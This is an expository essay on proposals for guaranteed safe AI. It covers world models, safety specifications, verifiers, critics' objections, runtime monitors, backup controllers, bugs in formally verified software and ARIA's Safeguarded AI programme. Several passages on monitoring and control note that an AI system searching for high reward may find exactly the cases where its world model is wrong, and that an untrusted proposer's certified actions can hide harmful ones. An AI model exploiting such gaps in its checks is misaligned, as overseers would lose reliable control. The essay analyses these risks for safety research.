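Worst-case planning protects the cart from traps that its hypothesis doesn't rule out. If the hypothesis allows any outcome in a gale and a fall is bad enough, the cart waits. The danger comes from choosing between hypotheses. Kosoy's algorithm acts on the most favorable remaining hypothesis, so it would test one of the two bridges by crossing it. A proof-checking agent that requires safety under both models would cross neither. To learn which bridge is sound, it would need a safe test, such as rolling a heavy stone onto each one. Fulton and Platzer's convergence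 theorem assumes that such a test always exists.

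## The dispute over world models in proposals for guaranteed safe AI

Every method so far that supports a claim about a single action needs a premise about the environment that data can't prove, such as a list of models, a norm, a slope limit or a partial hypothesis. Dalrymple and colleagues want developers of powerful AI systems to write such premises down in a "world model" and prove their systems safe relative to it, a family of approaches they call guaranteed safe AI. Critics doubt that anyone can write an accurate enough world model for the systems that cause the most concern.

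### A world model, a specification and a verifier

The proposal has three components. The world model describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world, the safety specification defines which effects are acceptable, and the verifier establishes whether the system meets the specification according to the world model.

In the formal version, a world model takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over the next state and the next observation. A specification assigns each combination of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, such as the probability that the cart stays out of the water. The verifier calculates or bounds this number, and the system qualifies if the result is in a permitted range.

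This is the three-step inference on a much larger scale. The world model takes the place of the confidence set. It can also express partial hypotheses because it can return sets of distributions.

The definition also requires the world model to cover all future effects of the system and its environment that matter to the specification and, where feasible, to overestimate the range of possible outcomes. The verifier can't check this because it works only with the model. For example, if a model of a bridge leaves out ice, the proof is still valid, and somebody has to notice that the bridge can freeze.

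Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this approach over testing because tests also depend on assumptions, which are harder to see. Suppose an autonomous car drives a million miles without an accident. We can then say with 95% confidence that its accident rate is below about three per million miles, but only while conditions stay the same. The limit might stop holding if human drivers got used to autonomous cars and drove more aggressively around them. A world model fitted to the same million miles would have the same weakness unless its designers thought to include the drivers' reaction.

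### Where the world model could come from

The paper ranks ways to get a world model by how much safety each would provide if it succeeded. The last column of the table gives the main unverified assumption that a safety argument would still need.

| Level | World model | What remains on trust |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | None, with assumptions left implicit in the training data | New situations resemble the training data |
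| 1 | A trained black-box simulator | The simulator is right about situations that the AI system's plans create |
| 2 | A learned generator of causal models, tested against models that people have made | An accurate model is among those it considers |
| 3 | Causal models that human experts have fully audited | The experts noticed every important omission |
| 4 | Models proved to be sound abstractions of physical laws | The laws apply, and the description of what is present is correct |
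| 5 | None, because the specification must hold in every possible world | Nothing about the environment |

Level 5 avoids misspecification completely, but few useful claims about physical safety are true in every possible world. The catch-all model had the same problem, since it allowed a crash whatever the car did.

Engineers already write models by hand for aircraft controllers and some self-driving cars. For more complicated environments, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that language models could write the world model as a probabilistic program, which people could read and audit. They expect that making the world model accurate will be one of the main difficulties.

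Another option is to learn the model from data. Many machine learning methods make confident errors in new situations, and the paper argues that Bayesian induction solves this problem in theory by keeping a probability distribution over many models. This works only if an accurate model is among them. The learner that had to decide whether a bridge was sound or damaged kept such a distribution and assigned almost all the probability to a wrong model. The paper recommends approximations that approach the exact Bayesian answer as computing power increases, but even the exact answer covers only the models under consideration. Level 2's test is more helpful here because if the learner assigns almost no probability to a well-supported scientific model, the designers know that something is wrong with its models or its prior.

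Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, adds that learned world models usually come without stated assumptions and operating limits, which a safety argument depends on. They are also better at prediction than at estimating the effects of changing the conditions. For example, if operators slow the cart down in high winds, the records may show more falls at low speeds. A model trained on these records could predict falls well and still wrongly imply that slowing down causes them.

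At Level 4, a model is a sound abstraction if it accounts for every step the physical system can take under the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues argue that current theories are completely accurate in certain domains, and that the specification can require the system to stay within them. This makes the laws a very good premise, but the laws of mechanics are the same whether or not a plank is loose, so a proof about the bridge also needs a correct description of its planks.

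### Has the difficulty only moved?

Hatfield-Dodds makes the objection most directly in his talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. He maintained Hypothesis, a widely used software-testing library, and says he likes formal verification but thinks many papers claim too much for it. He says of the plan to combine a world model, a specification and a verifier that "you haven't actually solved the problem, you've just moved it around a bit". Someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would prefer researchers to spend their time on threat modelling, which means listing what could go wrong and why.

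He also objects that AI models with billions of parameters are far too large for verification tools. This is a weaker objection to guaranteed safe AI, because the proposal doesn't require a proof about the parameters. The verifier can check the system's output and treat the system as a black box, as in the suggester-verifier architecture.

Other critics point to the limits of what engineers can prove today. Before the Perseverance rover landed on Mars in 2021, engineers used formal verification to rule out certain faults in its software. They had no proof that the rover would land safely, since that also depended on the atmosphere, the parachute and the electronics. Autonomous cars also lack a proof that they won't crash. The critics argue that such proofs would be extremely valuable, so manufacturers would already be using them if they were practical.

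Another objection is that even with a perfect set of physical laws, a model needs a starting state, which can be impractical to measure in detail. Scientists at Google mapped about a millionth of a human brain, and the data took up 1.4 petabytes. At that rate, a whole brain would take up 1.4 million petabytes. This matters because many of the risks people worry about involve AI systems interacting with humans.

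Dalrymple and colleagues anticipated part of this criticism. One of their replies is that *any* strategy for safe AI relies on beliefs about the world that could be wrong, and that a world model makes those beliefs explicit. This is a good reply to someone who favours a different strategy, such as threat modelling, which relies on such beliefs too. Explicit assumptions are also easier for regulators and outside experts to challenge, which may lead to corrections. But making assumptions explicit reduces misspecification only if someone finds the errors in them.

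Dalrymple and colleagues also argue that an AI system would need to carry out complicated plans very reliably to pose the most worrying dangers. They infer that if a system can do this, sufficiently accurate world models must be possible. The argument has a gap, because carrying out a plan requires knowing only one way to succeed, while proving an action safe requires accounting for every way it could cause harm. The AI system's knowledge may also be in a form that nobody can audit. Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that, for human behaviour, designers may have to choose between a model that people can understand and one that predicts accurately.

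### Conservative models

The strongest reply is that a world model can be true without being precise. A model that only limits a temperature to below 50 degrees is correct whether the temperature turns out to be 20 or 49. This also weakens the objection about starting states, because a proof may need only a limit on each quantity rather than its exact value.

Dalrymple and colleagues suggest treating people this way, with a world model that lists a range of possible behaviours without giving them probabilities. The verifier would have to establish safety for all of them. If the range includes what people actually do, this fully answers the objection about misspecification, for the same reason that a true partial hypothesis does.

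A model that allows a wide range of outcomes may make it impossible to prove that any action is safe. Suppose an autonomous car on a two-lane road passes oncoming cars with a gap of 1.5 metres. If the model allows the other drivers to do anything, one of them could swerve into the car, so no way of driving on that road is provably safe. If the model limits a sudden swerve to 1 metre, passing is provably safe, but the proof depends on an assumption about drivers that is sometimes false.

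In the dispute about DNA synthesis machines, the difficulty of the proof depends heavily on the specification. Hatfield-Dodds criticises a proposal to require proof that the DNA these machines make is safe for humans, which he thinks would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Dalrymple and colleagues mention a narrower aim, a machine that provably can't make certain pathogens. A machine that accepts only sequences on an approved list would need no model of human biology, but whoever approves the list would still need to know which sequences are dangerous.

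However, the paper also describes a more ambitious system that would verify that any given sequence's risk of harmful uses is below a set limit. One defender of the approach has suggested a conservative test for part of this problem. It would approve a sequence only if none of the virus's proteins could interact with a protein on the surface of human cells in a way that lets the virus in. This is much easier than simulating a human body, though it would reject some useful gene therapies. But the test is sound only if the model includes every way a virus can enter a cell. Influenza viruses attach to sugars on the surface of cells, so a model that represented only proteins could miss these viruses.

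A model can also come with an estimate of how likely it is to be wrong, like the 0.001 chance of error per step that left 37% confidence in a plan of 1,000 steps. That calculation assumes the chance of error at each step is at most 0.001 *given that the model has been right so far*. If 0.001 is only the overall chance of error at each step, the guaranteed probability that the model is right throughout the plan falls to 1 − 1,000 × 0.001, which is zero, because the errors might never occur together, and their chances would then add up to 1. Including such an estimate makes the guarantee account for possible model error, but it doesn't make the model less likely to be wrong.

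### The appeal to engineering practice

Dalrymple and colleagues point out that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within a decade. Once engineers understood the theory better, the failure rate fell below 0.4% per decade. Bridge engineers' models of wind, steel and traffic are imperfect, but they clearly save lives.

The example is good evidence that imperfect models can make structures much safer, but it doesn't resolve the problem of misspecification. The 0.4% comes from counting failures, not from a proof. Engineers also had many collapses to learn from, which isn't an acceptable way to learn about a system whose first failure could be catastrophic. And unlike a bridge, an AI system that searches for high-reward actions may find exactly the cases where its world model is wrong.

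Part of the disagreement is about the word "guaranteed". Critics take it to mean proof that a physical system won't fail, while the 2024 paper's definition also accepts bounds on the probability of failure and guarantees that hold only in the limit of infinite computation. Defenders now recommend the approach for areas that scientists understand well, such as electrical grids, and not for chatbots. The paper's examples were broader, ranging from translating computer code to household robots and stabilising the climate. The narrower range makes an accurate model more likely, but it leaves out many of the systems that people use most.

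### Runtime checks and a backup controller

Dalrymple and colleagues also recommend monitoring the AI system while it runs. If observations contradict the world model, a trustworthy backup system takes over and brings the system to a safe state. Switching the AI system off isn't always enough. For example, a car moving at speed is dangerous without a controller.

Critics have asked why anyone with a real guarantee would need a monitor. The guarantee is conditional, and the monitor checks for signs that the condition has failed. As with the ModelPlex monitors, these signs may come too late, so monitoring alone reduces the danger from misspecification but does not eliminate it.

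A backup can do more if it relies on weaker assumptions than the main controller, and the paper recommends such a backup for autonomous cars. In one version of this idea, the verifier checks only that the backup could still bring the system to safety after the main controller's next step, without proving that the main controller is safe in the long run.

The car in the earlier example travels at 20 metres per second, and its brakes deliver p times the commanded deceleration. Its main model assumes that p is at least 0.8, so the car plans to start braking 50 metres from an obstacle, but on ice it needs 80 metres to stop.

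- If the backup uses the same model, it also waits until 50 metres and the car crashes.
- If the backup assumes only that p is at least 0.3, it has to take over by 133 metres, which leaves plenty of room.

In the second case, the error in the main model does no harm. Safety depends on the weaker premise that p is at least 0.3, and on the car's ability to measure its speed and its distance from the obstacle. The car has to brake earlier as a result, although it can get closer if it slows down first. At 10 metres per second, the backup would not have to take over until the car was 33 metres from the obstacle. So this kind of backup protects against misspecification of the main model, provided that the backup's own model is right.

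The paper also proposes approving an AI system for only a short period, after which it has to pass verification again or shut down. With a 0.001 chance of a model error at each step, a proof covering 10 steps holds with a probability of about 99%. But after 100 such periods, the probability that the model has been right throughout falls to 37%. Short periods help only if the checks between them catch errors before those errors do harm, or if the designers update the model.

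### Bugs in verified software

Verified software offers some evidence about what can go wrong even when a proof is correct. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) examined three systems with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. A distributed system runs on several computers that have to stay consistent even when messages arrive late or a computer crashes.

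The researchers read the code and documentation, fed the systems disrupted network traffic and file operations, and checked whether a bug in one system also occurred in the others. They found 16 bugs:

| Where the bug was | Bugs | Example of a consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Shim layer, which connects the verified code to the network and the operating system | 11 | Servers crashed or returned wrong data |
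| Verification tools | 3 | The tools could accept incorrect programs |
| Specification | 2 | The proof didn't cover a property that users might expect |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

All 11 bugs in the shim layer came from a mismatch between the behavior the verified code relied on and what the layer did. For example, Verdi's server was written as if a single request to the operating system would always return a client's whole message. Sometimes the operating system returned only part of it, and the server crashed. Chapar used an algorithm designed for a reliable network, but sent its updates by a method that can lose or duplicate messages. One lost message could permanently hide an update from the clients of another server.

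Both sides of the dispute can use these results. Fonseca and colleagues spent more than eight months on the study and specifically looked for errors in the protocols, which are hard to get right. They found none, although mature unverified systems have many. The proofs seem to have eliminated the kind of error they covered, and the remaining bugs were in the parts that people had assumed were correct.

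The analogy with learned dynamics holds in that respect, because a proof about the cart also depends on something outside the proof behaving as expected. One of Verdi's bugs resembles the problem of an untrusted proposer. A client could hide a second command inside an ordinary request, and the server would carry it out. Such a request is unlikely to occur by accident, but someone looking for a weakness could find the bug.

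The programmers' task was easier in other ways. The network and the operating system are human inventions with manuals, so a careful reader could have discovered that messages may arrive in pieces, but there is no manual for the wind on a particular bridge. The unverified connecting parts typically had only a few hundred lines of code. Testers could also safely lose or duplicate messages as often as they liked, while testing a model of the bridge in the same way would mean sending the cart out in gales. The researchers built testing tools for the connecting parts that detect 13 of the 16 bugs.

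Fonseca and colleagues also caution against generalising from three research prototypes, and they can't know how many bugs they missed. Their study shows where verified systems can fail, but it doesn't give a failure rate we could apply to world models.

### What happened to Safeguarded AI

Safeguarded AI, a programme at the British funding body ARIA (Advanced Research and Invention Agency), was supposed to be the largest test of these ideas. Dalrymple led it when it began in 2024. It originally aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical areas with mathematical guarantees. The organisers hoped this would build agreement that powerful AI should operate only through a "gatekeeper" that checks its outputs.

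In November 2025, ARIA (2025) explained that it had stopped selecting a team to develop the machine learning part of the system because the programme's leaders expected rapid AI progress to produce many of the necessary capabilities soon without their help. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* page also reports that Dalrymple has moved to an advisory role.

Ammann, who now directs the programme, describes its new aim in *Safeguarded AI*, the revised plan from May 2026. ARIA moved the £18 million it had set aside for machine learning to tools for mathematical modelling and proof. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme now concentrates on making society more resilient, with cybersecurity as its first priority. The programme is due to end in late 2027.

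This is a sensible place to start, because software has far fewer unknowns than a power grid or a human body. For the same reason, the programme's first results will provide little evidence about whether anyone can build an adequate world model of a complicated physical environment. Even in cybersecurity, some premises concern physical objects. Dalrymple and colleagues note that attackers have broken into formally verified systems by exploiting the physical properties of their hardware.

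The programme is still working on physical environments. It is developing a modelling language for systems that combine software, continuous motion and chance. The language would represent both ordinary probabilities and uncertainty to which nobody can assign a probability. It would make conservative models easier to write, but the people or AI systems using it would still have to choose the right limits.

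### Proofs are getting cheaper

In 2024, Dalrymple and colleagues wrote that proving even fairly simple properties of software was very burdensome and required highly specialised work. They hoped AI would take over much of this work. AI systems have since become much better at finding formal proofs, partly because developers now train language models on feedback from proof-checking programs.

A system can find a proof without checking whether its premises are true. Given the premise that the brakes always deliver at least 0.8 times the commanded deceleration, it can prove that braking at 50 metres is safe. The proof is still valid on ice, but the premise may be false there. Ammann expects that as proof search grows, "the trust base concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". The programme therefore also funds tools that help people find hidden assumptions and counterexamples.

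Making proofs easier to produce can make a wrong premise more dangerous. In the earlier example of an untrusted proposer, only 1% of the 1,000 certified actions were harmful, but when their predicted rewards were shifted up by one standard deviation, the top-ranked action was harmful about 15% of the time. If proofs are so hard to produce that the agent can certify only 10 actions, the top-ranked action is harmful about 3% of the time.

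But if proofs are easy to get, designers could also rely on weaker assumptions. It is usually harder to prove that a controller is safe for every braking strength from 0.3 to 1.3, on any slope and with delayed sensor readings, than to prove it for one set of brakes on a level road. If an AI system can find the harder proof in an afternoon, designers have less reason to settle for the narrower model. They can also ask for a new proof whenever someone finds that the model omits something.
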